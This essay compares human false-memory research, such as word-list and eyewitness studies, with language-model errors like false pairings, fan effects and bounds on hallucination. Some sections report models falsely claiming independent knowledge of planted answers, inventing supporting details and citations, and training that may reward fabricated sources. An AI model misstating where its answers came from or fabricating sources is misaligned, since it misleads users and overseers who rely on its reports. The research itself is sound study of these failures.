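People can also remember something that nobody presented. The standard demonstration is the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) test. James Deese devised the basic method in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995. The experimenter reads out a list of words such as *bed*, *rest*, *awake*, *tired* and *dream*, all associated with *sleep*, which is not on the list. The listener then writes down as many of the words as they can remember, and may later mark which words on a second list were also on the first.

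In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, with lists of 12 words, people recalled the missing word 40% of the time. In the second, with a larger set of lists, they recalled it 55% of the time. On the later recognition test, they accepted the missing words about as often as words they had really heard, and many said they specifically remembered hearing the missing words.

According to the source-monitoring explanation, hearing *bed*, *rest* and *tired* brings *sleep* to mind, and the listener later mistakes having thought of the word for having heard it. A rival explanation is that people remember the general theme of a list better than its exact words, and *sleep* fits the theme. In a paper in the collection *New Trends in False Memory Research* (2022), Mark Huff, Glen Bodner and Matthew Gretz link lower false recognition to distinctive encoding, which means studying the words in a way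 that makes each one stand out. They attribute the reduction partly to better monitoring during the test.

The DRM test shows how strongly associations can affect memory, but it does not directly test memory for who did what. The word *sleep* was never on the list, whereas a false pairing links a real person or organisation to a real event.

### Bystanders identified as culprits

Eyewitness research offers a closer parallel to language models' errors. *False recollection of the role played by an actor in an event* (Kersten, Earles and Upshaw, 2013) describes an experiment by Robert Buckhout in which someone staged an attack on a professor in front of 141 students. Seven weeks later, the witnesses looked at six photographs. Only 40% identified the attacker, and 25%, including the professor, chose an innocent man who had been at the scene. Psychologists call this error *unconscious transference*.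 Copilot made a similar role swap when it described a court reporter as the defendant.

The bystander may have looked more like the attacker than the other men in the photographs did. To test whether seeing him at the scene made the difference, an experiment needs a control group of witnesses who never saw him there. Ross, Ceci and colleagues (1994) included one in *Unconscious Transference and Lineup Identification*. They showed people a film in which a male teacher appears and another man later steals money from a female teacher's purse. The control group did not see the male teacher. The line-up contained him and four other men, but not the thief, so the correct answer was to choose nobody. People who had seen the male teacher in the film were nearly three times as likely as the control group to identify him as the thief.

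There are at least three ways to explain this.

- *Familiarity.* The witness recognises the teacher's face, does not remember where she saw it, and concludes that he must be the thief.
- *Failed binding.* She remembers both men and what happened, but her memory has lost or mixed up the links between the men and their actions.
- *Mistaken identity.* She believes that the teacher and the thief are one man, and therefore remembers him both teaching and stealing.

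Ross and colleagues found strong evidence of mistaken identity, which they call "memory blending". Most people who had seen the teacher thought that he and the thief were the same person. In further experiments, people made this mistake when they first saw the thief, long before any line-up. The witness may therefore be remembering quite well, but remembering a wrong conclusion she reached during the film.

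When the researchers told people that the two men were different, the effect disappeared. This fits the mistaken identity explanation, since the correction removes the false belief that they were the same man. It also shows that people could still separate their memories of the two men. But it doesn't rule out the familiarity explanation, because people who learn that there were two men have a good reason to ask which one they are recognising.

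Davis, Loftus and colleagues (2008), in *‘Unconscious transference’ can be an instance of ‘change blindness’*, used a film that made the mistaken conclusion easier to reach. A man walks down the liquor aisle of a supermarket and passes behind a stack of boxes. A different man then emerges and steals a bottle. Immediately afterwards, a second innocent man appears in the produce aisle. More than half of the viewers did not notice that the man had changed. More of these viewers identified the liquor-aisle man as the thief than identified the produce-aisle man. Viewers who noticed the change did not show this pattern.

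Both innocent men appeared only briefly, so a general feeling of familiarity does not easily explain why viewers blamed the first man more, or why only those who missed the switch did so. Distracted viewers were less likely to notice the switch, as expected if keeping track of people takes attention.

These films were well suited to producing mistaken identity, and a much larger experiment found a smaller role for it. *Was He the Perpetrator or a Bystander?* (2023) tested 31,612 people and varied how well they could remember the culprit and the bystander, how alike the two looked, and who appeared in the line-up. The line-up could contain the culprit, the bystander, both, or an innocent suspect the witness had never seen. Transference occurred, but it was much weaker when the two men looked different or when witnesses had seen the culprit for longer than the bystander.

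The results gave most support to familiarity and to what the article calls poor source retrieval, in which the witness remembers the bystander but not where she saw him. Memory blending was "a distant third". The experiment's size is a good reason to prefer its ranking as a general rule, although mistaken identity may still be the main cause when one man seems to turn into another on screen. Transference also made a witness's confidence a poorer guide to her accuracy.

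### Remembering the action but not the actor

Kersten and colleagues designed experiments to isolate failed binding, which none of these line-up studies was designed to do. They used short films of everyday activities, each involving two women in different roles. For example, one woman might put a jacket on another, or hold a dustpan for her. In the first experiment, 32 young and 32 older adults watched 48 of these clips, half of them once and half three times. About 12 minutes later, they watched 60 new clips and judged whether a woman in each was playing the same role as before.

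The other woman in every test clip was someone participants had not seen before, and the researchers told them to ignore her. If both women had been familiar, a clip that reversed their roles would have contained two errors, and participants could have rejected it by spotting either one. The table shows how often participants answered yes.

| What the test clip showed | Young, seen once | Young, seen three times | Older, seen once | Older, seen three times |
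|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman in her original role (yes is correct) | 55% | 71% | 55% | 69% |
| The woman in the other role from the same event | 43% | 32% | 48% | 40% |
| The woman in a role from a different event | 34% | 25% | 41% | 39% |
| A new woman in a familiar role | 33% | 20% | 33% | 28% |

When both the woman and the action were new, people said yes only about 5% of the time, so they remembered a good deal about what they had seen, but much less about who had done what. Young adults who had seen an event once accepted a swapped role nearly as often as the correct one.

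The second and third rows of the table distinguish between two of the explanations. In both, the woman and the action are familiar, so familiarity alone predicts equally many errors. Failed binding predicts more errors when the woman and the action came from the same event, because a viewer who has both women and both roles in mind at once can link them wrongly. Across all groups, people made this error about 41% of the time when the woman and the action came from the same event and 35% when they came from different events. Nearly all of the extra errors came with the answer "absolutely sure", which suggests that people were recalling an event with the roles reversed rather than guessing from a vague feeling.

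The researchers checked this with 152 undergraduates, who had to say after each "yes" whether they specifically recollected the woman in that role or only found the scene familiar. The students again made more errors for roles from the same event. The difference was small, 24% against 21%, and came from answers where they reported recollecting the woman in the role. Failed binding is a real cause of role swaps in these experiments, but it adds only a few percentage points to a large number of errors that occur anyway.

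Familiarity explains some of the rest. Older adults accepted more of the wrong combinations than young adults did, whether or not the woman and the action came from the same event, and their additional errors mostly came with the answers "pretty sure" or "just guessing". But familiarity alone does not explain why seeing an event three times reduced the errors, since repetition should make both the woman and the action more familiar. People who clearly remembered a woman holding the dustpan could use that memory to reject a clip in which she did something else.

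In the last row, young adults who had seen an event once said yes to a complete stranger in a familiar role 33% of the time, almost as often as to a familiar woman in a role from a different event. For them, a familiar action seems to have mattered much more than a familiar face. Kersten and colleagues suggest that people sometimes recall the original event without its actors, so nothing in their memory contradicts the person they now see.

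It is unclear how far these results apply to crimes. The researchers note that the few earlier studies of memory for roles found little evidence of swaps, and that they used purse snatchings or unusual requests, such as asking for $20 in quarters. People may find it easier to remember who did something unusual. But much testimony is about who did something ordinary, such as standing in a particular place at a particular time.

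### People the witness already knows

The actors in these films were strangers to the viewers. Cash, Papesh and Harrison (2025), in *False Memories of Familiar Faces*, found that people do not always make fewer errors about those they can name. They showed 100 American students the faces of American celebrities and of European actors whom few Americans recognise. Each face appeared for two seconds in front of a place, such as a beach, a circus or a jail. Some faces appeared once, some three times in the same place, and some in three different places. In the test, which used new photographs, the students had to say whether they had seen that person in that place.

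When students had seen a face in three places and the test showed it in a fourth, they wrongly said they had seen it there for 28% of the celebrities and 16% of the unknown actors. For faces they had seen only once, the figures were 15% and 8%. For faces that had always appeared in the same place, the error rates for celebrities and unknown actors did not reliably differ. The errors were therefore most common for well-known people without a firm link to any one place.

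These mistakes can't come from mixing up two people, because the new places had not appeared with anyone else. Cash and colleagues conclude that the students had not firmly linked the celebrities to the places where they saw them, and that a strong feeling of familiarity overrode the more laborious judgement about whether the celebrity and the place went together. They connect this with the case of Dewey and Gerald Davis, whom a court convicted of abduction and sexual offences after a family friend wrongly accused them. The friend knew both men's names and how she was acquainted with them.

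But the students also said yes more often to celebrities when yes was the right answer. For faces that had appeared in three places, they accepted 63% of the correct pairs with celebrities and 34% of those with unknown actors. They scored higher with celebrities (1.57 against 0.82) on a measure that separates accuracy from a general readiness to say yes, where zero means no ability to tell correct pairs from incorrect ones. Knowing a person made the students more likely to accept a link between that person and a place, whether or not the link was real, but it did not make their memory worse overall.

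Researchers have since given several of these memory tests to language models.

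## The same memory tests given to language models

Word-list tests are the easiest of these to give to a model because the lists are already text. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave a DRM test to six open models, whose weights anyone can download. They put twelve lists into the first message of each conversation, then asked about 168 words one at a time, and repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight lists, sometimes with arithmetic problems before the test. The table shows how often each model wrongly said that a word had been on a list.

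| Model | Missing theme word (such as *sleep*) | Other unlisted words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |

De Langis and colleagues cite a human study in which people accepted the missing words 70% of the time. No model came near that, and the larger open models made almost no errors. Qwen2 7B accepted about a third of all unlisted words, related or not, so it was bad at the task in general. Cao and colleagues call GPT-4.1's result highly consistent with the human effect, which overstates the similarity. People accept missing and listed words about equally often, whereas GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of the missing words and every listed one. Two small open models in the same study accepted no missing words.

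The likely reason is that the list stays in the context, where the model can check a word against it. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument after finding that Qwen2.5-7B accepted none of 24 missing words. The paper also tests systems that cannot look back at the list. These turn each word into a series of numbers, called an *embedding*, and accept a test word if its embedding is close enough to those of the listed words. At a setting strict enough to reject every unrelated word, one embedding model accepted 14 of the 24 missing words, the same rate the team had reported in *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026). That is close to the human figure, but probably by coincidence, since another embedding model accepted only 5. Chatbots often use embeddings to find documents, so similarity alone could bring up an article about the wrong professor before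 the language model starts writing.

### Real parts, false pairs

Another experiment by Cao and colleagues is closer to a false pairing of two real things. They gave GPT-4.1 a list of statements that each placed a person in a location, then asked about the true pairs and about false pairs that recombined the same people and locations. With 32 statements, accuracy fell from 99.1% when each person and location appeared once to 91.5% when each appeared twice. Psychologists call this the *fan effect*. The more links an item has, the harder it is to verify any one of them.

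A longer version used made-up names for objects and locations, so that nothing learned in training could help. The model saw 980 pairs, in which each object went with between 1 and 20 locations. It recognised 97.0% of true pairs for items with one link and 98.8% for items with twenty, but the share of false pairs it accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. The model's typical odds against a false pair were about 110 to 1 for items with one link and even for items with twenty.

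All the true pairs were still in the context, so the model had the information it needed to reject the false ones. It accepted 12.7% of the false pairs in the first 280 questions and 64.9% in the last 280, by which time the context also contained hundreds of earlier questions about false pairs. In the human experiment with celebrities and places, familiar parts similarly made a new combination seem right. If the result extends to real names, a model would more easily link a large accounting firm with dozens of clients to the wrong scandal than a small firm. But the long test covered only one model and did not measure knowledge stored in the weights.

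### First values and latest values

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested what language models recall when later information replaces earlier information. Each model read a text that assigned a value to each of 46 categories, such as "impressionism" for visual art, and then kept changing it. The model then had to give either the first or the latest value for each category. With 3 values per category, the 39 models averaged about 94% correct on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern, with new information disrupting memory of the old more than the reverse.

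The researchers also classified about 15,000 errors, including some from 15 further models.

| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the right category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that appeared nowhere in the text | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly the correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

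When a model gave a wrong value, it was a real value from the wrong position more than nine times out of ten, and hardly ever an invented one. This error resembles a false pairing because every part of the answer is real.

The very low rate of values from other categories is limited evidence that peer swaps are rare. A peer swap is an error of that type, since it gives one actor something that belongs to another, but two accounting firms are much harder to keep apart than visual art, musical instruments and programming languages. A harpsichord is an implausible answer to a question about visual art, but almost any audit scandal could plausibly answer a question about Deloitte.

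### The model's own words and the user's

In psychology, *reality monitoring* is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human test of it for six open models. In half the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received one word and had to supply the second. It then had to say whether the second word had come from itself or from the user.

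When the question followed immediately, every model recognised all of its own words. Accuracy for the user's words ranged from 48% for Gemma 3 12B to 100% for Llama 3.3 70B. Many of the errors began when a model failed to copy the word it had been given, which Gemma 3 12B did 63% of the time in one version of the test. After such a failure, the right answer about the word's source is unclear.

The results changed when the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about them. They recognised 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, an average of 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Most models could barely tell their own words from the user's and tended to answer that the word came from the user. Llama 3.3 70B did much better. Telling the models after each answer whether they were right brought both figures to about 57%, leaving the average unchanged. This feedback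 led Gemma 3 12B to give the wrong answer more often than the right one.

People score well above chance in similar tests, though they too tend to credit their own words to someone else. The models' failure is odd because the transcript recorded who had written what. One possible explanation is that the longer conversations exceeded the context limit, which the researchers had left at the software's default, so the early pairs dropped out. The models are small or medium-sized by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the strongest systems.

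### Claiming to have known a planted answer

A model can also misstate the source of its answer without being asked for the source. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight model configurations 200 factual questions, each with a document that contained a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering. When a model adopted the planted answer, a simple program searched its reasoning for nearby phrases such as "I know" or "from my training".

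| Model | Answers that adopted the planted one | Share flagged as claiming independent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 363 | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 260 | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 286 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 259 | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 284 | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 298 | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking | 262 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 251 | 3.6% |

Some of the claims came with invented support. For a question about The Hague, the document gave the location as Douglas County. Llama wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska, but there is no such village.

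Jeripity Venkata warns that these rates are upper bounds, because about 40% of the flagged answers made no such claim when checked by hand. Correcting for this would reduce Llama's rate to about 9% and the rate for all the models together from 6.6% to about 4%. The true rates could also be higher, because the program could miss claims that were worded differently. Many of the answers must also come from prompts that told the model to use only the document, which gave it little reason to mention its own knowledge.

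A model's written reasoning was a poor guide to why it chose its answer. In one case, the document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude listed the same three facts about the astronomer under two different prompts, but it partly accepted the description under one, suggesting that there might be another man of the same name, and rejected it under the other.

### Asking a model for its source

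A model can talk plausibly about where an answer came from without monitoring its sources. Source monitoring requires that an answer from one source leave a different trace in the network from the same answer from another source, and that what the model says about its source depend on that trace. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a similar criterion for self-reports in general, that the report should share computation with the decision it describes. The model should also identify the source more accurately than an outsider who sees only the question, the documents and the answer.

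In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a trace exists. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. After each model answered, they altered the numbers it stores for each token it has read, which it uses through attention when processing later tokens. They then asked the model whether its answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge.

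In one experiment, models were given a document that said the capital of France was Tokyo, and they answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the stored numbers for the document or replaced them with those for an irrelevant sentence. Every model still reported that its answer came from the document, although it could quote the new sentence when asked. In another experiment, the researchers took two runs that had both produced "Paris", one after a document that said so and one after a sentence about snow. When they copied the stored numbers for the question and answer from one run into the other, the report always switched to match the run the numbers came from.

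The words of the question and answer were identical in the two runs, so the model could not have inferred the source from them. Its report depended on something left over from producing the answer, which meets the first two conditions for source monitoring, at least for very simple questions. But this leftover trace may show only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. The researchers also included only runs in which the model had given the expected answer and report before they changed anything, so the experiment does not measure how often such reports are right in ordinary use.

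There are reasons to doubt that they usually are. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about equally well. The answer "my own knowledge" also doesn't identify which document in the training data the knowledge came from, and models asked to name the document may invent one. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) asked Llama 2 for a citation for an answer it had just given about animals that feed on dead matter. It named and summarised a paper that does not exist.

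In all these tests, the question about the source came after the answer. Lindsay and Johnson's experiment on people suggests testing whether a model makes fewer false pairings when it is asked to identify its source before it names anyone. None of these studies included that test.

### How far the analogy holds

Three parts of the explanation for human memory errors apply reasonably well to language models. Similarity causes errors in both people and models, and the embedding tests are the most direct evidence of this. Plausibility also matters, since a model can support a planted answer with details that would fit if the answer were true. Finally, both can skip a check they could have made, as when GPT-4.1 accepted false pairs although the true ones were in its context.

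A language model trained on text lacks the perceptual detail and personal experience that people rely on. It receives a court report, a novel and a forum post about a stabbing all as tokens.

The larger difference is that almost all these tests concern text still in the context, where the model can in principle look up the answer, while many false pairings come from the weights, where it has no text to look up. Training keeps no separate record of which document taught the model what, though a model may learn a source that the text itself names, such as a newspaper. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to teach models to cite their training documents. Without such training, a model prompted to check its source may never have learned what the source was.

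Training may still leave a fainter trace in a model's hidden states. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared these states with and without a passage in the context to predict whether the passage had been in the training data. Its method reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95 on nine models, while methods that used only the probabilities of the text reached at most 0.60. However, the training passages were older than the others, and the method failed on another benchmark, so it may partly have detected the age of the text. Even a perfect version would show only that the model had seen a passage, not that a particular answer came from it.

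Barman and colleagues ran one of the few studies that compare how well a single model recalls information from its context and from its weights. Qwen2.5-7B, which made no errors on the word lists, answered every factual question correctly when a Wikipedia collection contained fewer than 50 similar passages, but only 11% when it contained more than 1,000. They attribute the drop to interference between similar facts in the weights. The difference between the word-list results and that 11% fits the idea that a model makes far fewer errors when it can look back at the text. But the two groups of questions may have differed in other ways, such as how obscure their subjects were. The researchers also declare a financial interest in the company Dynamis Labs.

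### "Source amnesia" and "confabulation"

Berberette and colleagues propose replacing "hallucination" with several terms from psychology, which they intend as metaphors. A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and a language model answering a question perceives nothing. *Confabulation* means producing false memories without intending to deceive. The term describes Llama's village in Nebraska well, because the model filled a gap with details that fit. But it covers almost any confident error, so it does not distinguish an invented murder from a real one blamed on the wrong man.

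*Source amnesia* means remembering a fact but not where one learned it. The term is useful here because it points to the missing link between a fact a model can output and the source of that fact. But "amnesia" suggests that the source was once stored and then lost, when the weights may never have held it in usable form. The term also describes invented citations poorly, since someone with source amnesia need not make up a source.

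Source amnesia concerns where information came from, whereas a false pairing is a mistake about who did what. A model could correctly identify the article behind its answer and still name the reporter as the criminal. Failed binding is the closer human parallel for that error.

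## Mathematical accounts of why recall fails and which wrong answer appears

A model that answers from its weights can be wrong even if every sentence it learned from was true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to become assistants. Their proof compares a model's task of producing a statement with a classifier's task of deciding whether a given statement is valid or an error.

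Any model that produces statements can also serve as a classifier: one calls a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The proof tests this classifier on a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors picked at random, with the cut-off at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. If the classifier does badly, the model must produce many errors too:

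error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ (delta), measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Here δ is the difference between how often the model's output lies above the cut-off and how often real text does.

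Suppose a regulator fined one of 1,024 firms and the training data didn't include which one. A model with no other evidence gives each firm a probability of 1/1,024, just below the cut-off of 1/1,023. The classifier therefore rejects every name, including the right one. It misclassifies all the valid statements, which make up half the test, so its error rate is 50%. No firm's probability is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/1,023, or 99.9%, which is also how often a random guess among 1,024 firms would be wrong.

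A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the bound, because such a model would match its training text very poorly and its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, where they expect δ to be small because training rewards a close match to the text. If a model's probabilities above the cut-off were all too high, training would tend to scale them down, because doing so would improve the match.

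### Facts that appear only once

How often a model has to guess depends on how many facts are missing from its training data. Nobody can count those directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them. For example, if an ecologist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, there is about a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species.

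The same reasoning works for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples that answer a question which the data answers only once. If N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and ln is the natural logarithm, then with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

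Suppose a model is trained on 100 million statements about who was responsible for an event, with 1,024 possible actors for each event. If 20 million of those statements each concern an event that appears in no other statement, the singleton rate is 20%. The next two terms subtract 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points, so a well-calibrated base model must be wrong at least 18.3% of the time. With only 1 million statements and the same singleton rate, the lower bound drops to about 8%.

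It would be easy to conclude that models get the singletons themselves wrong, but the theorem does not require this. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, which is what it would achieve by remembering everything it had read and guessing the rest. The singletons matter because they indicate how many questions the training data never answered. (Whether models also do worse on facts they have seen only rarely is a matter for experiment.)

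In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version that did not include questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

### Why further training may not stop the guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to make them more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this training because the best-known tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always answering. Even a blind guess among 1,024 firms earns 1/1,024 of a point on average.

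Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure it was firm B would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should decline. Answering raises its expected score only if it is more than 75% sure. But of ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, argues that such scores influence the choice of data, designs and training methods throughout a model's development.

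The arithmetic correctly shows what the tests reward, but not how much of a model's guessing comes from developers trying to raise test scores. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating their effects experimentally.

Naboulsi tried to find out whether rewards during training cause models to make up citations, using 900 questions and twelve open models taken from different stages of training. Further training raised the rate of made-up citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in models that had received further training, but not in the base models. This is roughly what one would expect if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. However, the models may have been following the instruction to supply citations.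 A more specific prediction also failed, as the increase was not greatest where the incentive to make something up was strongest. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward caused the made-up citations is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound assumes that the training data contain no errors, that the questions resemble those in the data and, for the singleton result, that the right answers are random. Errors in the data would probably lead to more wrong answers, so the bound is conservative on that point. The assumption of random answers is more of a problem, because a model whose training data omit the auditor of a large British company can still guess that it was one of a few big firms, and it will often be right.

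*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 version defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it made a statement that was not in Wikipedia, true or not. The 2025 paper avoids this by allowing any set of statements to count as errors.

For false pairings, the biggest gap is that the bound gives the number of errors but not which wrong names appear. It counts all 1,023 wrong names equally, so if a model is asked who audited Patisserie Valerie, answering "Deloitte" counts the same as naming a dairy. The theorem doesn't explain why a model would choose another accounting firm.

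The bound also does not explain all the errors that models make about facts they have seen. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

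### Facts that a model has seen but stored badly

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate how many errors a limited store must cause. They imagine N questions with K possible answers each, and choose the right answers at random. Training reveals M of the answers. The model compresses them into at most B *bits*, where one bit can record one yes-or-no choice, and then has to answer every question without looking anything up. Its error rate has two parts:

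error rate ≥ (M/N) × D + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second part is *missing coverage*: the model never saw the answer, so it guesses. The first is *lossy storage*: the model saw the answer but kept too little information about it. D is the lowest possible error rate on facts it has seen. It depends on B/M, the number of bits available per fact, and solves

log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1) = B/M

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). If B/M is at least log₂ K, the model can store everything it has seen perfectly and D is zero. If B/M is less than log₂ K, some errors on seen facts are unavoidable, however good the training.

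With 1,024 possible actors, log₂ K is 10, because ten yes-or-no choices are enough to single out one actor. Solving the equation for smaller budgets gives the following.

| Bits per fact | Lowest possible error rate on seen facts |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% |
| 9 | 6.5% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 0 | 99.9% |

Suppose there are 100,000 events, the training data name the actor in half of them, and the model has 250,000 bits to store these facts, or 5 bits per fact. The model must get at least 40% of the named actors and 99.9% of the unnamed ones wrong, about 70% overall. Doubling the memory could remove every error on the named actors and lower the overall error rate to 50%, but any further memory would be useless without more facts to store.

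To look for the same pattern in real models, the researchers taught them random facts that linked made-up names to digits from 0 to 9. They trained only an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights whose size depends on a setting called its rank. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave the wrong digit for a name it had been taught. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
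|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

The error rate rose with the number of facts, and larger adapters delayed the rise. In another test, each underlying fact determined the answers to ten questions. With 8,192 questions, the error rate was 9%, compared with 45% when every question had its own independent answer. This fits the theory, since a model has less to store when facts follow from one another.

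The experiment does not show that the adapters were full in the theory's sense. A digit takes about 3.3 bits, so even 28,672 facts need about 95,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes, far less than the size of an adapter for such a model. The errors may come more from how well training used the space than from how much space there was. Wang and colleagues treat rank only as a rough proxy for memory.

### Why a limited memory produces confident errors

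Wang and colleagues' model has to answer every question. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that even when a model can decline, declining to answer about the facts it stored badly is not the most efficient use of a limited memory.

In their version, the model receives a statement and gives its confidence that the statement is one of the facts it has learned. Facts are random and very rare among plausible statements. If training penalises misplaced confidence in the usual way, the best strategy is to give every fact high confidence and some false statements the same confidence. This works better than forgetting some facts or being slightly unsure about everything.

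In the simplest case, a store that accepts every true fact and a fraction f of the false statements needs about log₂(1/f) bits per fact. With 3 bits, f is 1/8, so for an event with one true actor and 1,023 false ones, about 128 false pairings would look as certain as the true one. Even with 10 bits, about one false pairing would remain.

Guo and Li found the predicted tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger models they trained further on book identification numbers. Their result could explain why models often state a false pairing without any sign of doubt. But the false statements the store accepts are random, so the theory doesn't explain why a model would confuse a firm with its rival.

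### A sum of attributes and a selector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) predicts which wrong answers should appear. It divides each fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. Two facts about an invented company C, for example, might be that its auditor was firm A and that its administrator was firm B.

In the arrangement that the researchers study, the network stores these facts in the embedding of C, the series of numbers that represents it. This embedding is the sum of codes for all of C's attributes, and the feed-forward block only selects the attribute that matches the relation in the question. A network could instead store the facts in its feed-forward blocks as a long list, with one entry for every combination of subject and relation.

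In a simplified example, the code for A is (1, 0) and the code for B is (0, 1). If the embedding of C has four numbers, it can store the auditor's code in the first two and the administrator's in the last two, which gives (1, 0, 0, 1). A question about the auditor makes the selector ignore the last two numbers and read (1, 0), the code for A. If the embedding has only two numbers, the codes are added together, which gives (1, 1). A and B then match equally well, so the selector can't identify which was the auditor.

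The researchers proved that the required embedding length is at most proportional to the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. They then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects with 16 relations each. Models with 128 numbers per embedding learned all the facts. The researchers checked that the feed-forward block was a selector by freezing it, inventing a new set of facts and calculating embeddings that encoded them. The frozen block often produced the right answers for the new facts, even though it had not been trained on them.

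They also trained models whose embeddings were too short, and classified the errors. The percentages in the last three columns of the table are shares of the errors, not of all answers. "Neighbouring" means among the ten nearest embeddings.

| Numbers per embedding | Correct answers | Right subject, wrong relation | Right relation, neighbouring subject | Attribute close to the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
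| 16 | 3% | 41% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 64 | 99% | 70% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Random errors | | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

At the three middle sizes, 78% to 84% of errors gave a true attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if the model had named C's administrator when asked for its auditor. Random errors would do this 0.37% of the time. Another 3% or so gave the answer for a neighbouring subject, roughly twelve times the chance rate. With 48 numbers, the models assigned an average of 36% of their probability to the correct attribute and 34% to the same subject's other attributes. When they were wrong, the correct answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

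### Role swaps and peer swaps

These two kinds of error resemble two kinds of false pairing, though this is an interpretation that the researchers did not test. Giving an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation looks like a role swap, as when Bard called Deloitte the auditor of Probuild instead of its administrator.

When a model gives the answer for a neighbouring subject, the error looks like a peer swap. If a user asks about a scandal involving Deloitte and the model describes one involving Grant Thornton, the relation is right but the attribute belongs to another firm. If the user instead asks who audited Patisserie Valerie and the model answers "Deloitte", the same mix-up would fall under the last column of the table, because "Deloitte" is close to the correct attribute, "Grant Thornton".

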